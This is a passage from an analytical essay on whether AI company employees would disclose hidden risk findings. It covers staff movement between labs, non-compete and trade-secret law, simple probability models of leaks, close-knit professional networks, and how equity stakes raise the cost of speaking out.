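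Jason Wolfe, also of OpenAI, gave the best reply: "Democratic decisions are impossible if the public and policymakers don't have the information". A person can describe a danger without explaining how to cause it, as Song's own comment does. More sensitive details can go to a regulator, but employers may not send them. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body if tests showed a model exceeded the company's limit for unacceptable risk. Google DeepMind said it aimed to share such information with governments where appropriate.

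Staff may also fear that criticism would weaken the most careful company. None of the comments on the statement makes this argument openly, but an Anthropic employee could plausibly believe it. The *AI Safety Index* gave Anthropic a C+, the highest grade of nine companies, and gave xAI an F. If a leak drove customers from Anthropic to xAI, more people would use models from a company that takes fewer precautions.

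However, a reputation for care is useful to outsiders only if it rests on evidence. The same index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to agreed danger limits. If loyal staff hold back bad results, customers and governments cannot tell whether the most careful company is still careful, and its rivals have less reason to match it. Evan Hubinger publicly backed Coxon's warning while still working at Anthropic, so not everyone there thinks criticism must stay inside the company. Employees who own shares in the company also have a financial reason to find the case for silence convincing.

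## Moves between rival AI companies

An employee who loses faith in one AI company can often find similar work at another, and so has less to lose by dissenting. People who move also take what they know about their last employer with them. A company that expects its staff to leave might therefore decide that hiding a risk finding is pointless, or it might tell fewer employees about it.

### How often technical staff move

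In June 2026 two of Google DeepMind's best-known researchers announced, two days apart, that they were leaving. Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the design behind today's language models, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on proteins, went to Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). By then all 11 of xAI's original co-founders had left, as The Next Web's *Musk’s trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026) noted.

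Famous departures are a poor guide to how often ordinary researchers move. Zeki Data, a British data firm, used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports the firm's finding that about two people joined DeepMind for each one who left in the third quarter of 2026, down from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. Of those who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 60% went to three competitors: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

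Zeki's analysis relies on public information, so it may miss some technical staff. It excludes managers, executives, interns and everyone in non-technical jobs. It also cannot show how many of the people who moved had seen findings about risk.

*OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) gives earlier figures from SignalFire, a venture capital firm. According to *#2 AI Labs*, an excerpt from SignalFire's findings, the firm measured how many employees hired at least two years earlier were still at the company at the end of their second year. SignalFire invests in technology companies, so it is not a neutral observer of the competition for staff.

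| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire, 2025) | Arrivals per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

A high ratio of arrivals to departures may only mean that a company is hiring fast. Zeki estimates that technical headcount has grown by roughly 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic. Suppose OpenAI began 2025 with 1,000 technical staff and grew at that rate, adding 970 people over the year. With 5.7 arrivals for each departure, it would have gained 4.7 people for each one who left, so about 206 people would have left, or 21% of the opening headcount. The same calculation gives 7% for Anthropic. Both results are rough, since growth in 2025 may have differed from the average, but they suggest that OpenAI was losing people quickly even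 as it expanded.

A proper comparison with Exxon and Johns-Manville would need retention rates for their scientists and doctors, because individual careers are weaker evidence. Kenneth Smith spent nearly two decades at Johns-Manville, and Haroon Kheshgi spent even longer at Exxon. Even Edward Garvey, who left Exxon early, stayed about five years. By contrast, a third of the recruits in SignalFire's figures for OpenAI had left within two years.

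### Why they are free to leave

Most of the leading AI companies are based in California, where non-compete agreements can rarely be enforced. Allen Matkins' *Newly Minted California Law Declares Void Noncompete Agreements Unenforceable*, a law firm's note, explains that since at least 1941 the state has, with limited exceptions, voided contracts that stop anyone from practising a lawful profession. The California Legislature's newer *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5* makes such a contract unenforceable wherever the employee signed it, and an employer that tries to enforce one commits a civil violation.

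Researchers have long linked this freedom to the spread of knowledge. In *Regional Advantage* (1994), AnnaLee Saxenian compared Silicon Valley with Route 128, the technology district around Boston. Engineers in the Valley changed jobs often and shared technical news with friends at rival firms, while the large companies on Route 128 valued loyalty and kept their work to themselves. Saxenian thought the Valley's openness helped it pull ahead, and attributed that openness mainly to culture and how companies there were organised.

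Ronald Gilson, a law professor, put more weight on the law. In *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999), he pointed out that Massachusetts enforced non-competes and California did not. Both states protected trade secrets, but a company suing over a secret has to prove what the engineer took, while a company enforcing a non-compete only has to prove where the engineer now works. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer tested the idea in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006) and found that computer workers in the Valley changed employers more often than those in computer clusters outside California. Workers in the Valley's other industries did not move unusually often, so the law cannot be the whole explanation.

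DeepMind is based in London, and British courts will enforce a non-compete they consider reasonable. Some of DeepMind's British staff could not work for a competitor for up to 12 months after leaving, according to four former employees cited in Slashdot's *Google DeepMind Has a Weapon in the AI Talent Wars*. Those staff kept their salaries during that time. One former employee quoted in TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* called a year "forever in AI" and asked who would want to hire someone who couldn't start until then.

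As written, California's law against noncompete agreements would cover a DeepMind researcher who left London for San Francisco. The California Legislature's findings in *CA SB699* say that the state's policy applies even to people who signed these agreements while living and working elsewhere. But a British court need not defer to a Californian statute, and few researchers would want to risk a lawsuit to find out whether it would.

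### Speaking out with another job available

Jan Leike, a prominent safety researcher, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024 and, as he left, criticised OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. Anthropic presents itself as the more careful company, so it was unlikely to hold this against him. But his criticism was a judgement about OpenAI's priorities rather than a finding about risk, so the case shows only that a job at a rival makes that sort of criticism less likely to harm the critic's career.

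Sought-after researchers can find work even when their last employer accuses them of misconduct. In January 2026 Mira Murati, head of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, dismissed her co-founder Barret Zoph, reportedly telling staff it was for "unethical conduct". OpenAI announced the same day that it was hiring him, and one of its executives told staff that the company did not share those concerns (Kahn and Goldman, 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*).

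However, nobody accused Zoph of leaking a risk finding. A company has a reason not to hire a known leaker, even if it welcomed the leak about its rival, because that person might reveal its own findings next. How often companies refuse for this reason is unknown. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a former xAI engineer who is suing the company over his dismissal and now heads a think tank on AI safety. He may have preferred that to a job at a competitor, so his case does not show that AI companies turn such people away.

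People who move may also want to come back, which gives them a reason to leave quietly. Zoph and two of the colleagues who left with him had worked at OpenAI before. Lilian Weng, another co-founder of Thinking Machines, was also reported to be rejoining OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. Axios adds that AI companies invest in one another and buy one another's services, so even someone who never returns may end up working with a former employer.

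A job elsewhere is therefore most useful to people who leave first and then criticise in general terms, and less useful to someone who reveals a finding. Some people keep quiet even after they move, as Arthur Vorwald did about the second mouse study. Employees who move can also lose unvested shares.

### What a rival learns and what the public learns

Staff who move between AI companies can compare practices that outsiders can only guess at, such as whether managers delay a release after a bad test result and whether evaluators get enough time to do their work. An evaluator who thought it normal for only three people to see a failed test may discover that other companies share such results widely, and realise that the old practice was a warning sign.

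But the knowledge that Saxenian and Gilson describe passed between companies and was mostly about how to make better products. The same is probably true of the knowledge most AI researchers take with them. When a DeepMind evaluator joins Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, the new colleagues who hear about a hidden finding have confidential findings of their own to protect.

Managers at the new company would have some reason to expose a competitor, since it might win them customers or persuade regulators that their own precautions were better. They would also have good reasons to keep quiet, because their own model might have the same flaw, a scandal could bring stricter rules for everyone, and the competitor might retaliate by revealing what its own recruits knew. They could get much of the benefit without publicity by testing their own model for the problem. This would make the model safer, but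 the public would still know nothing about either company's findings.

Even a company with a strong motive to embarrass its rival may reveal very little. After xAI sued OpenAI in 2025, OpenAI (2025) told the court that a finance executive had left xAI because he refused to tolerate unlawful activity he had seen there, and had later joined OpenAI. The executive had set out his claims in a demand for arbitration, which is usually private, and OpenAI's summary of its defence did not say what the activity was. These are one side's untested claims in a lawsuit, and nothing in the summary suggests that they concern dangerous AI. They do show that an accusation can become public without the details needed to check it.

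A mover's knowledge also goes out of date. It covers the company only up to the day they left, and a one-year non-compete means it is at least a year old when they join a rival. Moves are therefore unlikely to reveal an alarming test result while the company is still deciding whether to release the model. They could do more to expose secrets like those Johns-Manville kept for decades, because many of the people who knew would change employers in that time.

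### Lawsuits against people who leave

Companies that cannot enforce non-competes can still sue over trade secrets, meaning confidential information that is valuable because competitors do not have it. xAI accused Xuechen Li, a senior engineer, of copying its source code after he accepted a job at OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, September 2025) required Li to hand over his personal devices, online accounts and passwords for up to 14 days. It also barred him from working on generative AI for OpenAI or any other competitor, or discussing the subject with their staff, until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its confidential information.

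Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported that Li's lawyer was also worried about a possible criminal case. Li has denied wrongdoing and never started work at OpenAI.

xAI's separate case against OpenAI failed. In February 2026 Lin found no indication that OpenAI had encouraged Li or another engineer to copy code, according to Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*. In June she dismissed the case for good, as South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported. Li had given a presentation about his work while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin reasoned that a ruling against OpenAI could "expose employers to liability any time they inquire about a candidate's past work".

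The decision makes it safer for companies to ask such questions, but it gives less protection to the people who answer them. xAI's case against Li was still active when Lin dismissed its case against OpenAI, and an individual engineer is far less able than OpenAI to afford years of litigation.

Apple's dispute with OpenAI gives some idea of how often people who change employers are accused of taking secrets, although Apple is not an AI company in the sense used here. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees (The Irish Times, *Apple sues OpenAI and two former employees for alleged theft*, 2026). It later said that at least 11 more had kept or used its information (Law360, *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*). OpenAI says 400 people have moved to it from Apple (The Straits Times, *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*, 2026), so Apple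 has accused about 3% of them.

OpenAI and the two employees deny the claims. In a countersuit in November, OpenAI said that Apple had created a situation in which it could accuse "virtually any departing employee" of theft, according to CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets* (2026). But OpenAI itself accused a worker who had spent six months at OpenAI of taking confidential documents back to Apple, which denies the counterclaims, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026).

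A 3% chance of an accusation is small, but an order like the one against Li could stop a researcher from working for months. These lawsuits are about source code and hardware, not risk findings, but a sensible employee who is about to leave will take no files at all rather than try to separate safety evidence from trade secrets. OpenAI requires new staff to agree not to bring in or use confidential information from earlier employers. Someone who later decides that the public should know about a finding will probably have to describe it to a reporter from memory.

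### How companies respond to turnover

If enough people leave, managers may conclude that a bad result will come out anyway and that publishing it first would look better. OpenAI's scheme for reporting misbehaviour by its models could be an example, but it followed a leak to Reuters, and OpenAI did not link it to staff moves.

The evidence that companies are becoming more secretive is stronger. DeepMind tightened its rules on publishing research, partly to stop competitors from benefiting. A company that limits access to its training methods for the same reason may also unintentionally hide test results, because a report on a dangerous ability often describes how the model acquired it.

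Turnover could therefore mean that fewer staff know about a finding, but that each of them has more outsiders they might tell. Managers cannot restrict access indefinitely, because engineers cannot fix a flaw they do not know about. But if six evaluators can handle a finding alone, it is easier to tell nobody else than to publish it.

### Leaving instead of protesting

The economist Albert Hirschman's work gives a reason to think that easy movement between companies could make secrecy worse. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) argues that people who are unhappy with an organisation can either leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). When leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality are often the first to go, and the organisation loses its best critics. In Hirschman's example, customers who might have demanded better service from the Nigerian railways sent their goods by road instead,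 and the railways, which could rely on public money, had little reason to improve.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, reportedly because they thought it was scaling up its technology without enough safeguards. They created a company more interested in safety, but OpenAI lost people who might have objected from within. SignalFire later found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to one in Anthropic's favor.

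Concern about risk only partly explains these moves. Anthropic also offered researchers autonomy and shares that were rising in value, and a source told Axios that Dario Amodei worried about people joining for the money rather than the mission. But if safety-motivated staff gather at one company, there will be fewer of them elsewhere to notice an alarming result or object when managers hide it. xAI's safety team is tiny, and when safety researchers avoid the company, hardly anyone there is likely to do either.

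Hirschman also saw that the possibility of leaving can strengthen a complaint, because managers listen more carefully to people they might lose. Alexander Turner's plan for Jeff Dean to threaten to leave Google relied on this. The threat is strongest when it is clearly about principle, which is hard to show in an industry where people often change employers for money. OpenAI has reportedly offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million to stop staff from joining a start-up. When a researcher threatens to resign over a hidden test result, a manager used to such bargaining may respond with a better offer. If the researcher leaves anyway without explaining why, outsiders will probably assume that a rival paid more.

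## A small professional community and the arithmetic of leaks

When a researcher resigns over a hidden test result without saying so publicly, friends at other companies may still hear the real reason. Many people who work on AI risk trained together, write papers together or have shared a house, and any one of them could tell a journalist. But their friendships can also make them hesitate to do so, and what friends tell one another is often too vague for a stranger to check.

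### Housemates, co-authors and a shared office

In 2016 Dario Amodei, then a researcher at Google, lived in a group house in San Francisco with his sister Daniela and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, visited regularly. A 2026 *Wall Street Journal* article, which To Vima republished, traces the feud between OpenAI and Anthropic to that house. Dario Amodei joined OpenAI later in 2016, and Daniela followed. At the end of 2020 they left with nearly a dozen colleagues and founded Anthropic.

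The household also linked OpenAI to its funders. In 2017 Karnofsky's organisation, Open Philanthropy, recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI that gave him a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed in its announcement that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it and lived in the same house as Karnofsky.

OpenAI had about 60 staff at the time. It now has thousands, and most have never met the people in that house, so the founders' friendships are weak evidence about the workforce today. Some newer ties are similar, though. Fortune (2023) described AI workers living and working together in "hacker houses" in San Francisco's Hayes Valley, which people had started to call "Cerebral Valley".

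Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs a shared workspace for people from dozens of AI safety organisations, including some in industry and government. Its job advertisement *Site Operations Lead* gives weekly attendance as over 100 people in one version and over 200 in another. The programme for one of its workshops lists speakers from Anthropic, xAI, the UK AI Security Institute and two non-profits, followed by dinner. Constellation notes that one speaker worked at xAI but was presenting research done at Anthropic. Constellation has an interest in looking well connected, and its figures don't show what the people who share the building tell one another.

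Training creates similar ties. MATS takes mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as from outside groups, so people who trained in the same year may end up at rival companies. They can keep in touch at conferences and through online forums such as LessWrong. One conference, The Curve, brings together people who disagree about the future of AI, and its founder later joined Constellation's staff.

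The best network data come from *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), which covers 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Roytburg and Miller sorted authors by whether their papers were about AI safety, which includes the risk of losing control of advanced systems, or AI ethics, which is more concerned with present harms such as biased algorithms. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one group, and that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two.

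If news follows the same routes as co-authorship, an alarming result would spread easily among safety researchers but reach ethics researchers through only a few people. This matters because ethics researchers are less likely to share the safety community's reasons for discretion, since many of them think talk of future catastrophe distracts from present harms. But Roytburg and Miller studied all authors, not just company staff, and left out papers that had not appeared at a conference, so their results don't show how many friendships link OpenAI to Anthropic.

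Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic talk to journalists. The *Wall Street Journal* based its article on interviews with current and former employees of both companies, and quoted an internal message in which Amodei called OpenAI "mendacious".

### The chance that somebody talks

A simple model shows why the number of people who know a secret matters so much. Suppose that each person who knows has the same probability, p, of disclosing it in any given year, and that nobody's decision affects anyone else's. One person then stays quiet for a year with probability 1 − p. For the secret to survive t years, all n people must stay quiet in every one of those years, so the chance that it comes out is

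1 − (1 − p)^(nt).

Nobody has measured p for AI company staff, so any value is a guess. If p is 1%, a secret known to five people has about a 10% chance of coming out within two years, and a secret known to 50 people has about a 63% chance.

Friendships can increase the number of people who know a secret. If six evaluators know about a failed test, the chance of disclosure within two years is about 11%. If each of them confides in two friends, 18 people know and the chance rises to about 30%. That assumes the friends are as likely to talk as the evaluators and that people believe them, which is doubtful when they have only heard about the test secondhand.

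The formula also assumes that everyone is equally likely to talk. Suppose instead that 49 of the 50 people would never say anything and the other has a 50% chance of speaking out each year. The average is still 1%, but the chance of disclosure within two years rises to 75%. One determined person can therefore matter more than a mild willingness to talk spread across the group. Managers could also greatly reduce the risk by keeping that person away from the secret.

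### Estimating p from secrets that came out

The best-known attempt to put a number on p had nothing to do with AI. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that huge conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would quickly fall apart. He estimated p from three real secrets that insiders had exposed:

- the internet surveillance programme PRISM at the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013
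- the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis in Alabama and withheld penicillin after it had become the cure, until Peter Buxtun exposed it in 1972
- unsound forensic testing at the FBI, which Frederic Whitehurst exposed in 1998

For each secret, Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time it came out. He then worked out how likely each person must have been to leak it.

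| Secret | People Grimes counted | Years until exposure | Estimated p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| FBI forensic tests | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes used the lowest figure to argue that a moon-landing hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would almost certainly have come out within four years. For smaller groups, his figures are much better news for the people keeping the secret. About 2,500 people could keep one for five years with only a 5% chance of exposure. If we put his three estimates into the formula above, 50 people would have between a 0.04% and a 2.4% chance of being found out within two years. (Grimes's own formula is slightly different, because he treats the yearly chance of a leak as an average number of leaks per year. For p as small as this, the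 two give almost the same answer.)

These low figures depend on how many people Grimes counted as knowing each secret. For PRISM, he counted the entire staff of the NSA, most of whom probably knew nothing about it. He deliberately chose high counts to make secrets look as easy to keep as possible, so his estimates are a poor guide to a small team. At the FBI, he counted 500 forensic staff, although only 28 analysts worked on the hair comparisons at the centre of the scandal. If only those 28 knew, p would be about 0.4% a year, and a secret shared by 50 people with the same p would have roughly a 35% chance of exposure within two years.

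Another bias works in the opposite direction, because Grimes could only study secrets that had come out. Imagine 100 similar secrets, of which ten come out within six years. The real chance of exposure is 10%, but someone who looked only at those ten and assumed a 50% chance would estimate p at more than six times its true value. Grimes acknowledged this problem but thought his generous headcounts more than made up for it. He may be right about conspiracies on the scale of a fake moon landing. For a secret shared by a few dozen people, we don't know which error is larger.

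Critics found other faults within days. A reader with the username nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed out that when the number of people keeping a secret fell over time, Grimes's equations allowed the probability that it had already leaked to fall too, which is impossible. Grimes (2016) fixed the equations in *Correction*. The mistake did not affect the results for groups of constant size, including the ones above. Another reader objected that three cases were far too few to give a general value of p, especially when one estimate was more than 50 times the other two. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, added no cases and used the lowest estimate from 2016 again.

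The philosopher Kurtis Hagen wrote the most thorough critique, *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022). He objected to the headcounts, the biased sample and the length Grimes gave the Tuskegee study. The study began in 1932, but Grimes started counting in 1947 because he considered it unethical only once doctors were withholding penicillin. Hagen replied that the doctors had been deceiving the men from the start. Counting all 40 years would lower the estimate of p for that case from 4.2 to about 2.6 in a million.

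Hagen also discusses another philosopher M Dentith's objection that none of the three whistleblowers had taken part in the wrongdoing. They worked for the institutions responsible, found out what was happening and objected. For AI companies, this means that n should include people in neighbouring teams who might come across a finding, not just those who helped to hide it.

### When everyone stays quiet for the same reason

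The formula's most doubtful assumption is that people decide independently. Suppose that everyone who knows about a finding shares a view of what a scandal would do. Either they all think it would help a more reckless rival, and nobody talks, or they all reject that argument, and each has a 2% chance of talking each year. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the average p is still 1%, but the chance of a leak can't exceed 50% however large the group is, whereas with independent decisions it would approach 100% as the group grew.

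| People who know | Chance of disclosure within two years if they decide independently | Chance if they all share one view |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 9% |
| 50 | 63% | 43% |
| 500 | Over 99.9% | 50% |

When people share one view, the chance of a leak hardly changes in a group of five, but in a group of 500 it falls from near-certainty to about one half. Telling more people cannot raise it further, because half the time none of them is willing to speak.

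AI company staff have many reasons to think alike. Safety-motivated staff have often read the same arguments, including that they do more good by staying inside. People at the same company have signed similar contracts, own shares in the same business and hear the same explanations from managers about why a result is less alarming than it looks. One lawsuit against a former colleague can frighten all of them at once. In the Manhattan Project, patriotism had a similar effect on a far larger workforce.

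When hundreds of staff have kept a secret for two years, their silence is weak evidence that the secret is harmless. If they had decided independently, their silence would have been remarkable, and an outsider could reasonably have concluded that there was little to tell. But if they all accept the same argument for discretion, they have in effect made one decision, so their silence is little better evidence than one person's.

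People can also encourage one another to speak. An employee who sees a colleague leak something and keep their job, or sees a newspaper take the story seriously, may decide it is safe to do the same. The formula leaves out this effect too, which would make disclosures come in clusters with long silences in between.

### How close networks enforce silence

*Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital* (1988), by the sociologist James Coleman, explains how a close group can control its members. Suppose an evaluator depends on both a manager and a friend at another company. If the manager and the friend have never met, each can only react to the evaluator's behaviour separately, but if they know each other, they can agree that the evaluator has behaved badly and encourage each other to act. Coleman described a network with such links as "closed" and argued that closure lets a group enforce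 its norms.

His best-known example was New York's wholesale diamond trade. Merchants let each other take away bags of stones to inspect in private, without insurance or a formal contract. Many of them lived in the same Jewish community in Brooklyn, prayed at the same synagogues and married into each other's families. A merchant who stole a stone would have lost friends and relatives as well as customers, so hardly anyone needed to go to court.

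The San Francisco group house was a closed network in Coleman's sense. A researcher who angered that household in 2017 would have upset a senior figure at OpenAI, a member of its board and a major funder of AI safety research. Nothing suggests that the household punished anybody, but an ambitious young researcher would have understood the risk without being warned. Today someone who leaks a finding may also lose housemates, co-authors and people who would have recommended them for their next job, and even a generous offer from a rival company would not replace all of them.

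Closure strengthens whatever norm the group already has. If AI researchers thought it shameful to hide a grave finding, the same friendships would put pressure on people to reveal it. The community's view of secrecy therefore matters a great deal, and part of its tradition favours caution about disclosure. In the group house in early 2016, Brockman argued that if AI was going to change everyone's life, its makers had to tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. Amodei and Karnofsky doubted it was wise to broadcast such expectations, and Amodei said it would be better to tell the government first. A year later, Open Philanthropy wrote that institutions might need to keep some major breakthroughs secure to prevent misuse or accidents.

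*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, contains a serious argument for this caution. It concerns groups of well-meaning people who can each release something dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. If everyone acts on their own judgement, the person who most underestimates the danger decides for the whole group. The more people who can act, the more likely one of them is to get it wrong. The philosophers therefore recommended that people in this position give more weight to what the others think.

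A larger group makes both welcome and reckless disclosures more likely. Waiting for colleagues to agree before disclosing something makes much more sense for instructions that would help an attacker than for news that a model failed a safety test. If each of six evaluators waits for the other five to agree, one cautious colleague can keep them all quiet. The people they would naturally consult work for the same company and own its shares, so their agreement is not the independent check that the argument for waiting requires.

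The AI community is much more open than the diamond trade. It includes thousands of people who never go to Constellation or read LessWrong, and some of its leaders openly dislike one another. Its solidarity also varies. The Information's *Ai Research* page noted in June 2026 that researchers at competing companies had rushed to defend Anthropic against the Trump administration in February, but did not seem to be doing so when officials effectively banned its most advanced models. A network this divided is worse at punishing people who talk, but it may also be less willing to protect them.

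### Gossip and evidence

Members of a community can talk freely about personalities and still reveal almost nothing about risk. Sources told the *Wall Street Journal* that Amodei wore a panda costume at Daniela's wedding, and that Karnofsky proposed to her with a film in which her stuffed animals came to life. They described arguments behind closed doors and who had felt slighted over a meeting with Barack Obama. They also said Amodei had compared OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies that knowingly sell a harmful product. This is a grave accusation from someone who used to direct OpenAI's research, but the article gives no test result or incident to support it.

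Even a specific claim may have little effect without proof. Grimes assumed that any leak would expose a secret, but Hagen disputes this using Grimes's own examples. Snowden was not the first to reveal large-scale surveillance by the NSA. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at the phone company AT&T, alleged that his employer was giving the agency access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also raised the alarm. Newspapers reported some of this and Congress took an interest, but little changed until Snowden produced documents.

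The Tuskegee case was different because the evidence was already in medical journals. Once enough people paid attention, nobody could deny what the doctors had done, but getting that attention was hard. Before Buxtun succeeded, a group of Black professionals that included an employee of the Public Health Service had sent an editorial condemning the study to *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, and nothing happened.

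AI risk findings are usually more like the NSA's secrets, since outsiders cannot rerun the tests. Several people telling the same story may add little confirmation. If five researchers all heard about a failed test from one evaluator, a reporter who calls all five still has only one original source.

Rumours are still useful to someone who can follow them up. A reporter who hears one knows which team to approach, and may find a person with documents or outside researchers who have noticed the same behaviour. A regulator with the power to demand records might need only the name of the test and the date it was run, which an evaluator could pass on without copying any files.

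## Company shares and the price of speaking out

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, and an employee's whole financial future can depend on them. An evaluator who tells a regulator the name and date of a hidden test could therefore lose a great deal of money if the company finds out, even if the evaluator copied no files.

### From a promise to cash

Employees usually receive shares through a grant, which is the company's promise to hand over a stated number if they stay. Under a common schedule, a quarter of the shares vest after the first year and the rest vest in instalments over the next three. Companies often add new grants each year, so even long-serving employees usually have some unvested shares.

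Some grants are restricted stock units, which become shares when they vest. Others are stock options, which give the right to buy shares at a fixed price. For an employee who can buy at $80, a 10% fall in the share price, from $100 to $90, halves the gain from $20 to $10. For an early employee who can buy at $1, the same fall reduces the gain by only about 10%.

While a company is private, staff can rarely sell vested shares except through a tender offer, an organised sale to investors. The company decides when to hold one, who may take part and how much each person may sell. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion, Reuters reported, although the company had authorised sales of more than $10 billion. A few months later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) described a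 similar plan at Anthropic. Anthropic staff then offered fewer shares than investors were ready to buy. The staff probably expected the price to rise, and it did, but keeping their shares also left them with more to lose from a scandal.

### Anthropic's listing

A stock-market listing eventually lets staff sell their shares without waiting for a tender offer. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, and trading began the next day. According to Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held a combined $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average. Early hires raise that average. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, puts at least 400 of them at $100 million or more, so a recent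 recruit may hold only a small fraction of the average.

Most of that wealth cannot yet be turned into cash. Before a company lists, insiders normally agree not to sell their shares for a set period, called a lock-up, so that heavy selling does not push the price down. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports from the prospectus that Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages, and Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026) gives the final dates.

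| Date | Shares that holders may sell |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Up to 315 million, held by current and former staff, consultants and non-founder directors |
| 15 December and 5 January | Up to 303 million more on each date |
| 19 January and 2 February | Up to 353 million more on each date |
| Shortly after the results for 2026 | Another 1.7 billion |
| By mid-May 2027 | The rest, for most holders |
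| By mid-November 2027 | The rest, for the founders |

That group could sell 10% of its locked-up shares on the first day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). If each person could sell a tenth, an employee with the average stake could have raised about $4 million before tax, provided enough of it had vested. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that many staff cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring.

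The shares give staff little power to make the company disclose anything. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) assigns 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters to a company that the co-founders control. Other employees also receive a special class of shares, but can vote with them only on certain matters.

Staff at Google DeepMind and Meta, by contrast, hold shares in large listed companies, so they can sell after vesting. These companies have many other businesses, so one alarming test result would probably move the share price less.

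### Three ways to lose money

Speaking out can cost an employee money in three ways. Dismissal normally means losing unvested shares. The company might also cancel vested shares or stop their owner from selling them, as OpenAI once threatened to do in its exit agreements. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign such an agreement in 2024, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. Finally, speaking out could lower the price of any shares the employee still holds.

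Suppose three evaluators at a private AI company each consider revealing a finding under their own name. The figures are invented. Each expects a 60% chance of dismissal, a 5% chance of losing the vested shares, and a 50% chance that the news will lower the share price by 3%, which is an average fall of 1.5%. If U is the value of the unvested shares and V the value of the vested ones, the expected loss is

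0.6U + 0.05V + 0.015(0.95V + 0.4U).

The last term counts only shares that the evaluator would still own after the first two risks.

| | Recent recruit | Early hire who has sold nothing | Early hire who has sold $30m of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unvested shares | $2m | $2m | $2m |
| Vested shares still held | $3m | $40m | $10m |
| Cash from earlier sales | None | None | $30m |
| Expected loss of unvested shares | $1.2m | $1.2m | $1.2m |
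| Expected loss of vested shares | $150,000 | $2m | $500,000 |
| Expected loss from a lower price | $55,000 | $582,000 | $155,000 |
| Total expected loss | $1.4m | $3.8m | $1.9m |
| Total as a share of stock and cash | 28% | 9% | 4% |

Unvested shares make up about 85% of the recruit's expected loss, so a rival that hired the recruit and replaced those shares would remove most of it. For the early hire who has sold nothing, vested shares make up the largest part of the expected loss, even though the chance of losing them is only one in 20. With these probabilities, vested shares add more to an employee's expected loss than unvested shares do if they are worth more than 12 times as much. The risk to vested shares mostly disappears once the company is listed and the shares are in the employee's own brokerage account.

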